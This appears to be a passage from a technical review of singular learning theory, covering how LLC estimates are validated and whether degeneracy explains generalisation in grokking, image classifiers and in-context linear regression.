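*Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the difference between the empirical and population covariances goes to zero in probability as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. This holds in general, including at degenerate minima. Under a stronger condition on the data, the average error also goes to zero. The proof requires a bounded set of weights, a loss analytic in the weights, and a form of the relatively finite variance condition for the observable. It covers all perturbations at once by showing that the coupling kernel, which generalises the loss kernel, converges for almost every pair of examples. With frozen weights, the theorem applies to the version without the unknown density factor, which is the one researchers compute.

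The theorem bounds the absolute error, and susceptibilities usually shrink as nβ grows. In the one-weight model χ is (b − a)/(nβ), so a formula that returned zero for every dataset would also be consistent in this sense. The estimator does much better in that model, with an error relative to χ of order 1/√n, but the theorem doesn't establish such relative accuracy for networks in general. Experimenters need relative accuracy for the excess loss, because its response shrinks as 1/(nβ)² at a non-degenerate minimum.

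The theorem also assumes exact averages over the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly set aside the error from SGLD. They cite a 2016 result by Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh that SGLD with a constant step size remains biased no matter how long the chain runs. They add that the usual convergence guarantees rest on assumptions that degenerate losses probably violate. The case for SGLD in this setting is therefore empirical so far. Hitchcock and Hoogland have argued for judging samplers by how well they explore the neighbourhood of one solution, and provide benchmarks for this.

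The theory of the LLC and of the excess loss assumes that w* is a local minimum of the population loss, but training stops at a checkpoint that is at best close to one. For the loss w²/2 with nβ = 100 and γ = 10, a checkpoint at w* = 0.1 is one posterior standard deviation from the minimum. The LLC estimate is then −0.04 instead of 0.5, because the samples have lower loss on average than the checkpoint. The pull towards the checkpoint also shifts the posterior away from the minimum, so the tilt ΔL = −2w, which should leave the excess loss unchanged, produces a susceptibility of 0.00017. That is larger than the response from the asymmetric minimum in the table. A non-zero response is therefore evidence about the shape of a minimum only when the checkpoint's distance from the minimum is much smaller than the posterior's width.

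## Does measured degeneracy track test error?

SGLD has no convergence guarantee at degenerate minima, so LLC estimates need checking against known values before anyone compares them with test error. Deep linear networks are the main test case because exact formulas exist for their learning coefficients.

### Estimates against exact values

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them, so it can compute only linear functions. Many sets of matrices have the same product, which makes its minima degenerate. With two layers of one weight each and a correct output of 0, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², the cross-shaped example from earlier. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC, λ, among the global minima. For two layers of 10×10 weights that must reproduce a matrix of rank 5, it gives λ = 47. A non-degenerate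 minimum with the same 200 weights would have λ = 100.

Furman and Lau used the formula to test the SGLD estimator. They drew random networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to about 100 million weights, generated data with each one, and estimated the LLC at the generating weights. They tested 93 to 100 networks at each size up to 10 million weights and 54 at the largest, and some runs diverged. The estimates matched the formula at every size, including when the sampler started from weights that gradient descent had found. On a small ReLU network, SGLD also agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that computes every gradient on the full dataset. This agreement shows that random batches add little error, but it would not reveal an error that both samplers share, such as one caused by a chain too short to explore the flat directions.

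The formula gives the lowest LLC of any global minimum, whereas Furman and Lau sampled around randomly chosen global minima. This hardly matters in the 200-weight example, where the LLCs of the minima range only from 47 to 50. But in a network of forty 10×10 layers whose correct output is always 0, the lowest LLC is 27.5, while a minimum where one matrix is zero and the others are invertible has an LLC of 50. An estimate close to the formula's value is therefore not necessarily close to the LLC at the point where the sampler started.

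Hitchcock and Hoogland (*From Global to Local*, 2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose own LLC they could calculate. They compared SGLD with four other samplers, two of which, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, adapt each weight's step size to the size of its recent gradients. They tested networks of up to about 100 million weights for the most degenerate minima, but stopped at about 10,000 for less degenerate ones because the exact calculation is so slow.

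In networks of about 10 million weights, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. In the small networks, SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima and too low at the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were systematically too high at typical minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both errors widen the gap between a typical minimum and a very degenerate one, so the order of two estimates is more trustworthy than the size of the difference between them. Both studies present their errors as plots and give no average percentage.

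When Hitchcock and Hoogland applied the samplers to an attention head in a four-layer transformer, RMSProp-SGLD returned no number if the step size was too large, while SGLD could return a wrong but plausible number, which is easy to miss. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a head, so they compared the samplers on the transformer only for stability.

Deep linear networks also lack one important kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the LLC of these networks always equals half the codimension of the set of minima. The loss w⁴, by contrast, has a single minimum on a line, so the codimension is 1, but its LLC is 1/4 instead of 1/2. The benchmark therefore never tests a sampler on an isolated quartic minimum. Furman and Lau say that the accuracy of LLC estimates for nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can calculate the exact values.

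### Before, during and after grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small networks that learn arithmetic from part of a table of answers. It is a good test case for the theory because the training data stay fixed and the network fits them well both before and after the jump, so training accuracy can't explain the change in test accuracy.

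In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 53. The full addition table has 53² = 2,809 entries. Each network has one layer of 1,024 hidden units that square their inputs. They repeated the run with 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone.

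Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The LLC rose during this period and peaked before validation accuracy jumped. It fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC kept falling for a while after both accuracies levelled off, then settled. At equal training accuracy, the network that generalised had the lower LLC estimate, as the theory predicts.

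Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trace rose and fell with the LLC until the end of the jump, then rose while the LLC kept falling. The jump therefore gives no reason to prefer degeneracy to curvature as the explanation. But the later separation shows that a network can become sharper without losing accuracy, which counts against curvature as a general guide to test error.

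Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, is a possible common cause of better generalisation and a lower LLC. Cullen and colleagues used it in these runs, and Liu and colleagues had linked grokking in 2023 to changes in the overall size of the weights. If so, generalisation and the LLC will move together even if neither affects the other.

The paper's exact formulas do not predict the fall either. For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues assume that the K hidden units keep their random starting weights and that only the output weights fit the data. λ is then at most pK/2, which is 27,136 for p = 53 and K = 1,024. For the generalising solution, all the weights can move, and the formula gives K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896. They measured the opposite order. The two values come from different models, since the first leaves out the hidden weights. They note that the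 second value falls if the solution effectively uses fewer hidden units, but the solution would have to use about a third of them or fewer for the value to drop below the upper limit for memorisation.

The second value also cannot be right for this network, because the formula gives 161,792 independent ways of changing the outputs, while the whole table contains only 2,809 × 53 = 148,877 output numbers. The paper presents the formula as a generic reference value and tests only how it scales. In the experiments, the final LLC did grow linearly with both p and K.

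The growth with K is informative about test error. Networks of every width eventually generalised, but the wider ones ended with a higher LLC. No single LLC value separates networks that generalise from those that don't, so comparisons make sense only within one architecture. The λ/n theorem helps little here because it describes the limit in which λ/n is small, and even the lowest value that the paper's formulas allow for memorisation, 2,782.5, makes λ/n about 1 with the full table as training data.

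The LLC ranks the two solutions but doesn't describe the path between them, so it doesn't explain why the jump comes so late. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) draws on Arrhenius's law from chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier it must cross. The paper hypothesises that the waiting time grows exponentially with the amount by which the transition changes the free energy. For addition modulo 53, the analysis includes only the 168 runs in which grokking occurred, about a third of the total. If some of the other runs hadn't yet jumped when training stopped, leaving them out biases the waiting times downwards.

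### Image classifiers: optimiser, regularisation and labels

Lau and colleagues measured the LLC of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed one training setting at a time and trained five networks for each value. Learning rates ranged from 0.005 to 0.2, and batch sizes from 16 to 1,024. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch or more momentum was associated with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, although most networks reached a training loss close to zero. Stronger L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also lowered the LLC.

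The most direct evidence that estimated degeneracy tracks test error in an image classifier is a set of trends along a few training settings, in one architecture on one dataset. These trends do not establish that the LLC would predict which of two networks trained with the same settings has lower test error, or how networks that differ in several settings at once would rank. Each setting may also affect the LLC and test accuracy separately.

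The sampler raises another problem. Lau and colleagues used one SGLD tuning for each series of experiments so that the estimates would be comparable. They removed negative and diverging estimates by hand and say these were rare. In the learning-rate series, each chain had 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the estimate used the last tenth of them. With 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600. We can use these figures to calculate how much a single quadratic direction adds to the estimate, assuming exact gradients and a start at the minimum.

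| Curvature of the direction | True contribution to λ | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The chain is too short to spread out fully along the flatter directions. Each of these directions contributes to the estimate nearly in proportion to its curvature, so their total contribution behaves like the Hessian trace. Two networks with equal LLCs but different curvatures can therefore receive different estimates. If a high learning rate leads to flatter minima, this effect alone would lower the estimated LLC. The ResNet18 result may therefore partly reflect flatness. Longer chains would show how much, since the contribution of each non-degenerate direction should then rise to one half.

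Random labels provide a harder test of whether measured degeneracy tracks test error. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks could perfectly fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, so a useful measure of generalisation should distinguish it from a network trained on the true labels. Lau and colleagues didn't compare the two in their ResNet18 experiments, which kept the dataset fixed.

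Theory only partly predicts how the LLC depends on the labels. If a model is linear in its weights and uses squared error, its curvature depends on the inputs and not on the labels, so a fit to random labels has the same LLC as a fit to the true ones. Cullen and colleagues' formula for a network with frozen hidden weights is an example, since no property of the labels appears in it. Any difference in LLC between true and random labels must come from how the network changes its hidden layers.

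If the labels are pure noise, the population loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same class probabilities. A network that has memorised the noise is therefore not at a minimum of the population loss, and its LLC is meaningful only if we treat the finite training set as the whole distribution. In that case, the λ/n theorem does not apply to new images.

### The older debate about flat minima

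The idea that flat minima generalise better is much older than the LLC. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should overfit less because their weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to specify.

Keskar, Mudigere and colleagues revived the idea in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2017). They trained several networks with small and with large batches. The large-batch networks fitted the training data equally well but did worse on test data, in some cases by about five percentage points. They also ended in sharper minima, as measured by the largest rise in the loss within a small box around the trained weights. Lau and colleagues found an effect of batch size on the LLC that points in the same direction.

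In the same year, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that the layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled to make the curvature arbitrarily large without changing any output. Sharpness in this sense can't determine test error, because networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and compared over 40 measures by how well each ranked the networks by generalisation. Some measures based on sharpness were among the best, especially those that scaled the perturbation of each weight to the weight's size. Several measures based on the norms of the weights ranked the networks the wrong way round.

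Later evidence was less favourable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of sharpness that do not change under rescaling, on networks including image classifiers trained from scratch and large pretrained models fine-tuned on images or text. Sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalisation in some experiments and hurt it in others. In several cases the sharper networks had better out-of-distribution accuracy.

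The rescaling objection does not apply to the LLC itself, because a smooth and invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged, but the estimate can still change. For example, measuring the weight in units ten times smaller turns the loss w²/2 into w²/200, and with nβ = 100 and γ = 10 the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.045. Furman and Lau got stable estimates when they rescaled the layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude, but they set each layer's step size by hand, using the rescaling factor they had applied. In a trained network this factor is unknown, so the sampler has to adapt the step sizes itself.

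The results of Andriushchenko and colleagues are harder to answer because their measures were already invariant under rescaling, so invariance is evidently not enough for a measure to predict test error. The ResNet18 evidence also has the weakness they identified, since the LLC might follow the learning rate rather than generalisation. Separating the two would require cases where a higher learning rate makes test accuracy worse, to see whether the LLC follows the learning rate or test accuracy. The reversed results on out-of-distribution accuracy also call for caution, because the λ/n theorem does not cover such data.

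In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues raise objections that apply to the LLC itself. One is the problem of checkpoints that are not minima. Another is that weights with the same average loss can compute different functions unless that loss is the lowest possible. Part of the degeneracy may therefore come from trading errors on some examples for errors on others. This matters for a language model, whose loss never gets close to zero, but little for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly.

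Their other objection is that the LLC measures only exact degeneracy. Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Very close to the minimum the quadratic term dominates, so λ = 1/2. Further out the quartic term dominates, and the volume grows as if λ were 1/4. With c = 0.1, exact posterior averages give an estimate of 0.27 at nβ = 100 and 0.49 at nβ = 1,000,000. For a finite dataset the first estimate may be more relevant, because it describes the region where the posterior lies, but it is not the LLC and it changes with the amount of data. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the exponent at a chosen loss level, and say that how to choose it is an open problem.

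They also suggest replacing the training loss with a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the trained network, which makes the trained weights always a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) likewise measures volume by the change in a network's outputs. Its method needs only a few samples and no pull towards the trained weights. It estimates the volume itself, including the constant factor that the LLC ignores. In a finite network that factor can matter as much as the exponent, as it did in the comparison of the pentagon with the hexagon.

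### Whether gradient descent follows the posterior

Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would explain test error only if gradient descent tended to pick the solutions that the posterior favours. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Joar Skalse, whose criticism of singular learning theory appears above, tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). They trained small networks many times on the same data and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set came up. They then estimated the posterior probability of the same patterns with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks. The estimated probabilities correlated strongly with how often gradient descent found each pattern.

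The test concerned functions, whereas the LLC describes the neighbourhood of a single weight setting. A function's posterior probability sums the contributions of all the weight settings that compute it. The Gaussian-process approximation also leaves out most of the changes in the hidden layers. The agreement supports a shared preference for certain functions, but it does not show that degeneracy causes that preference.

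Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks without gradients in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). One of their methods was to draw random weights until a network fitted the training data. These networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. This suggests that volume alone can account for much of the generalisation. But random guessing works only for tiny training sets. If each additional binary label halves the share of weights that fit, fitting 32 labels takes about four billion guesses.

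Peleg and Hein used similar random networks in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and found that widening the network improved generalisation after gradient descent, but not in randomly drawn networks that fitted the same data. Deepening it affected both kinds similarly. Volume cannot explain the benefit of width in these experiments, so some of it must come from the way gradient descent searches. Like Chiang and colleagues, Peleg and Hein could test only small training sets.

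In grokking, a network spends a long time at a solution that generalises poorly before it moves to one that generalises well. The posterior for a fixed training set does not change during the run. If it gives more weight to the generalising solution, the network is not a typical draw from the posterior during the delay, and its position reflects its starting point and path. The eventual move is consistent with the hypothesis that training ends where the posterior is concentrated. Cullen and colleagues use singular learning theory only to rank the solutions, and regard a full theoretical link between the posterior and gradient descent as an open problem.

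The ResNet18 results are also difficult to explain because the posterior depends on the model, the prior, the data and β, but not on the learning rate or batch size. Networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes had different LLC estimates and test accuracies, so they cannot all be typical draws from the same posterior. Work by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) may explain this. They showed that gradient descent with a constant learning rate can behave approximately like sampling from a posterior whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. A higher temperature is equivalent to a smaller nβ, which gives degeneracy more weight relative to loss, and this matches the direction of the ResNet18 results. But their analysis approximates the loss near the minimum by a quadratic function, so it does not cover degenerate minima.

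## Task diversity and the choice between memorising and generalising

In the grokking and image-classifier experiments, the dataset stayed fixed while training time or the optimiser's settings changed. With in-context linear regression, researchers can instead keep the network and training procedure fixed and vary one property of the data. The two main candidate solutions also have exact formulas, so researchers can check which one a network resembles at any point in training.

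### The task and its two reference solutions

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can work out a new task from examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In the regression version, a task is a list t of eight numbers. A prompt contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The loss is the squared error, averaged over the 16 predictions.

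Before training, the experimenter draws M tasks from a Gaussian distribution, where M is the task diversity. Every training prompt uses one of these tasks, with fresh inputs and noise. Since no prompt repeats, the network can memorise only the set of tasks. Tests of generalisation use new tasks from the same Gaussian.

One reference solution, which the papers call dMMSE and which is called the memorising predictor here, assumes that the task is one of the M training tasks. It averages them, giving each task a weight proportional to

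exp(−(sum of squared errors of the task on the earlier pairs) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The other solution is ridge regression, which makes no use of the training tasks. It estimates t as

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the earlier inputs and y lists the earlier answers.

Suppose each task is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and −1, and σ² = 0.25. If the prompt comes from a new task, 0.5, then after one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the memorising predictor estimates 0.96 and ridge regression estimates 0.4. After ten such examples, the estimates are 1.00 and 0.49. The memorising predictor is more accurate on the training task 1, where a single example with x = y = 1 gives an estimate of 0.999, compared with 0.8 for ridge regression.

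For any finite M, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, and ridge regression has the lowest possible loss on new tasks. The gap between their training losses narrows as M grows, because a large set of Gaussian draws resembles the Gaussian itself, but it narrows slowly. With σ² = 0.125, each early example gives about 3 bits of information about the task. Identifying one of 128 tasks takes 7 bits, or two to three examples, and identifying one of 32,768 takes 15 bits, or five examples. Ridge regression needs about eight examples, because the task has eight unknowns.

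### The task-diversity threshold

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained eight-layer transformers with many different numbers of tasks, M. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they began to beat the memorising predictor on new tasks, but had a higher training loss than it did.

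Raventós and colleagues then gave the networks more training prompts without adding tasks. This favoured memorisation with up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tasks, but from 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks onwards it brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though one would expect more prompts to favour memorisation at every M. The researchers call the point between these values the task-diversity threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered it. In a smaller network the threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it.

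The threshold grew only roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 unknowns to 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so the networks can't have generalised by having a training task close to every new one. They also outperformed a version of the memorising predictor that replaces each training task with a small Gaussian cloud.

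### Networks that generalise first and memorise later

Below the task-diversity threshold, networks can generalise for a while before they memorise. Singh and colleagues reported this transient generalisation in a classification task in 2023, and Panwar and colleagues then observed it in linear regression. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies it in detail and tries to explain it with the free energy formula.

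Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights at 23 finite task diversities, from M = 1 to M = 32,768, and at infinite M, where every prompt had a new task. All the networks started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps of 1,024 prompts each. The training used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have caused both generalisation and a low LLC here, as it could have in the grokking runs. The task sets were nested, so every network trained on the first task, which let the researchers compare all the networks on it.

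They measured how close the network was to each reference solution by the mean squared difference between their predictions, and tracked the network's loss on new tasks throughout training.

| Training tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Course of that loss | Final network resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 40 | no lasting fall | memorising predictor |
| 6 and 8 | 1,360 and 1,860 | partial dip, then a rise | memorising predictor |
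| 16 to 128 | 2,570 to 14,700 | falls towards ridge regression's loss, then rises to the memorising predictor's | memorising predictor |
| 182 and 256 | 24,900 and 29,700 | falls, then rises part of the way | something in between |
| 362 or more | 28,300 or later | falls towards ridge regression's loss and stays near it | ridge regression |

The threshold in these networks lies between 128 and 362 tasks, far below the one that Raventós and colleagues found. The two values are not directly comparable, because the studies used networks of different depth and width, and different noise levels. Carroll and colleagues also determined their threshold from the final networks, not from the effect of extra data.

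In a second analysis, which did not presuppose the two solutions, Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's 8,192 predictions on 512 prompts at about 2,200 checkpoints, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they varied most. The second direction tracked the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor. At low diversity the networks' paths led straight to the memorising predictor, and as M rose they bent increasingly towards ridge regression on the way. The first two directions account for only 27.5 per cent of the variation, and principal component analysis can produce curved paths even from random drift. Carroll and colleagues therefore trust the bend only because it coincides with the fall and rise of the loss on new tasks.

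### The trade-off between loss and degeneracy

Carroll and colleagues apply the free energy formula to weights that implement ridge regression and to weights that implement the memorising predictor. In this formula, the loss term outgrows the LLC term as n increases.

With very few tasks, the memorising weights are expected to have both a lower loss and a lower LLC, because storing a few tasks is simpler than solving regression problems. Loss and LLC then both favour memorising at every n, so the network should move directly to the memorising weights.

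At intermediate diversity, there are more tasks to memorise, so the memorising weights should have the higher LLC, but they still have the lower loss. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term and the network approaches ridge regression. As training continues, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, and the network eventually moves from ridge regression towards the memorising predictor.

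When task diversity is high, the loss gap is small and the LLC gap is large, so the changeover from ridge regression comes very late. For example, if the LLCs differ by 20, the changeover comes at n ≈ 215 for a loss gap of 0.5 and at n ≈ 43,000 for a gap of 0.005. Training would end long before ridge regression stopped being the favoured solution.

On this account, a preference for degenerate minima does not guarantee generalisation. With a handful of tasks, this preference would favour memorising outright, and with a few dozen it delays memorising without preventing it. The data determine the outcome by setting the loss gap between the two solutions and the complexity of the memorising one. The degenerate solution here is the one that works on new tasks, and more training on the same tasks makes the model lose it, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn of a degenerate solution that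 is an unwanted shortcut.

### How well the formula fits

Carroll and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating the LLC of each final network. At low diversity, where the final networks memorise, the estimate rose with M. It passed the ridge regression value, which they took from the network with infinite M, at about the diversity where transient generalisation begins, as the explanation requires.

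Above 32 tasks, however, the estimated complexity of the memorising networks stopped rising, although transient generalisation continued up to 128 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may only partly implement the memorising predictor. The estimates therefore do not confirm, for most of the transient range, that memorising becomes more complex as tasks are added. The later departures from ridge regression would then have to come mainly from the shrinking loss gap.

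Sampling adds uncertainty to the LLC estimates. Each SGLD chain ran for 4,000 steps of size 0.00005 at nβ = 30, with the first 2,500 discarded. As in the ResNet18 experiments, chains this short undercount the flatter directions. With exact gradients, a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.19 to the LLC instead of 0.5. Carroll and colleagues also report that the chains had not fully settled for the final networks trained at low task diversity, which are the networks used to estimate the LLC of the memorising solution.

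A larger problem is that the estimates describe the neighbourhoods of final networks, whereas the explanation concerns the ridge-like weights that a network passes through and leaves. Those weights may not be a minimum of the loss for, say, 64 tasks, in which case the free energy formula does not apply to them in its usual form. Their LLC under that loss could also differ from the value measured with infinite M, because changing the data can change λ. Raventós and colleagues found that the loss rises sharply along the straight line between networks trained with few tasks and those trained with infinite M, which suggests separate basins. But gradient descent doesn't travel in straight lines, and a curved path might avoid the rise.

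Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC during training. For some of the smaller intermediate diversities, it jumped at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if a complex solution replaced a simple one. For larger intermediate diversities, the jump was weaker or absent, possibly because a general decline in the LLC across all the networks hid it.

In the formula, n is the number of examples in a posterior, which is only similar to the number of training steps. A rough calculation for 128 tasks shows how much they differ. Five, six and seven examples leave 3, 2 and 1 of the eight directions undetermined, so ridge regression has an average squared error of at least 3, 2 and 1 at those positions. By then the memorising predictor has almost always identified the task. Averaged over all 16 positions, these three alone create a gap of more than 0.3 between the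 two predictors' losses. The network moves away from ridge regression after 14,700 steps, or about 15 million prompts. If n were the number of prompts, a changeover at that point would require an LLC difference of at least 270,000. At nβ = 30, an LLC estimate that large would mean that the sampled networks have an average squared error of about 9,000, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of about 8.

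The mismatch is worse with the true log likelihood, which multiplies the loss gap by 64 (for 16 predictions per prompt and σ² = 0.125) and raises the required LLC difference to about 17 million. The LLC of a network with 2.65 million weights cannot exceed 1.3 million, so a Bayesian learner that had seen the same prompts would have switched to memorising much earlier. The trade-off can therefore explain at most the order of events. Carroll and colleagues claim no more than this, and they say that the principle governing gradient descent is still unknown.

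### Whether the threshold is permanent

In the Bayesian account, the memorising solution eventually replaces the generalising one for every finite task diversity M, so the observed threshold might only mark where training stopped. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training their smaller networks four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They also found that the training step at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47 for most task diversities below the threshold, though this pattern broke down near it. They concluded that undertraining does not fully explain the threshold.

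A fourfold extension of training is weak evidence if the time networks take to shift towards memorising rises steeply with M. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that it does. They reproduced both the effect of diversity and transient generalisation in three settings: linear regression, classification, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. In the urn task, the time until a network was as close to memorising as to generalising grew superlinearly with M. Even at high diversity, the networks kept moving slowly towards memorising, which contradicts the claim that more training only brings them closer to the general solution.

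Other results suggest a real limit. Carroll and colleagues found slightly lower thresholds in smaller networks, so limited capacity may play a part, although they doubt that it explains a threshold near 256 tasks in a network with millions of weights. They also consider whether networks lose the ability to change late in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained networks on sequences from many random chains and measured the delay between learning the general solution and beating its training loss. The delay grew with the number of chains, and a fitted curve extrapolates to an infinite delay at about 7,000 chains, but a finite experiment cannot distinguish an infinite delay from a very long one.

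### Explanations without the LLC

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the transition by a similar trade-off but measure complexity differently. Their log odds in favour of memorising are a loss term minus a complexity term. The loss term is the loss gap multiplied by the number of training steps raised to an exponent below 1, so evidence accumulates more slowly than steps do. They measure each predictor's complexity as the size of the smallest file they get by compressing the code and data it needs. With three constants fitted per setting, the model closely matched the transformers' predictions on training tasks, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression.

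The slow accumulation of evidence is in the direction that the calculation for 128 tasks requires. But the good fit with file sizes is evidence for some penalty on complexity, not for degeneracy in particular. Wurgaft and colleagues call it a crucial limitation that they assume file size reflects how complex a predictor is to implement in a transformer, and they suggest architecture-dependent measures such as the LLC as an improvement. They did not fit the model to prompts from new tasks, where generalisation matters.

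Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that ridge regression is approximately the low-degree part of the memorising predictor, so their account doesn't require the two solutions to compete. When the prompt is long, ridge regression's prediction is close to a multiple of the sum of y_i(x_i·x) over the earlier pairs. This is a polynomial of degree three, because each term multiplies three entries of the prompt. The memorising predictor contains nearly the same polynomial plus terms of higher degree, whose sizes depend on how the set of training tasks deviates from a Gaussian. A learner that learns low-degree terms first will therefore generalise before it memorises.

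They derived this for kernel regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed functions, and observed the full sequence in networks with fixed random features. The error on new tasks was lowest once the network had learned the degree-three term, after roughly a million prompts, and rose again after about ten million as the network learned higher-degree terms. In such models the loss is a quadratic function of the trained weights, so all minima form one flat set with a single LLC. Transient generalisation can therefore occur without any difference in degeneracy between solutions. Observing it is not in itself evidence for Carroll and colleagues' account of transformers, though this result doesn't refute that account. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives another mathematical treatment in which the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily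 when there are many.

The polynomial account also predicts that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks match the mean, covariance and higher statistics of a Gaussian, rather than simply on how many tasks there are. Turnbull and Simon trained a fixed-feature network on just four tasks, each with three unknowns. They placed the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which gives them mean zero and equal variance in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and showed no sign of memorising after a billion prompts.

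They then tested transformers on sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance. One set was ordinary Gaussian draws. Two others were symmetric about zero. One of these had its kurtosis, the fourth-order deviation from a Gaussian, reduced to 30 per cent, and the other had it removed. The network trained on ordinary draws memorised first, the one with reduced kurtosis memorised later, and the one without kurtosis still generalised when training ended. The symmetric sets also lack the skewness of ordinary draws, so only comparing those two with each other isolates the effect of kurtosis. The lowest achievable training loss differed slightly between the sets, but Turnbull and Simon argue that the differences are too small to explain the delays.

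The range of the training tasks matters, as well as their number and statistics. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew training tasks from a cap on a sphere and test tasks from the opposite side. Transformers generalised across the whole sphere once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The kurtosis experiment can test the LLC explanation because it keeps the number of tasks fixed and the loss gap nearly fixed. If the trade-off between loss and degeneracy controls when networks memorise, those that memorise later should have a higher LLC afterwards. If the LLCs are equal, the delay must come from the order in which gradient descent learns the terms of the polynomial.

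## Automata and physical data: tests where the structure is known

The exact formulas for in-context regression describe what a network predicts, but not how it computes the prediction. Susceptibilities are meant to give information about that computation. In a language model, nobody can independently check whether a pattern of susceptibilities reflects a real mechanism, because nobody knows the mechanism. Two studies from 2026 therefore tested the method in settings where part of the answer was already known. One used programs small enough to write out in full, and the other used networks trained on simulated physical systems.

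### A smooth loss for programs

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape and is in one of a few states. For each pair of symbol and state, a table gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Such a table can't change gradually, so it has no loss landscape. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) make gradual change possible by replacing each table entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. An ordinary machine assigns probability 1 to a single option for each entry, while a machine near it has a small probability of using a different option.

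Let e_x(w) be the probability that the noisy machine w gives the wrong answer on input x after a fixed number of steps, and let the loss L(w) be the average of e_x(w)² over the inputs. Both vary smoothly with w. The loss is zero at every ordinary machine that answers all the inputs correctly.

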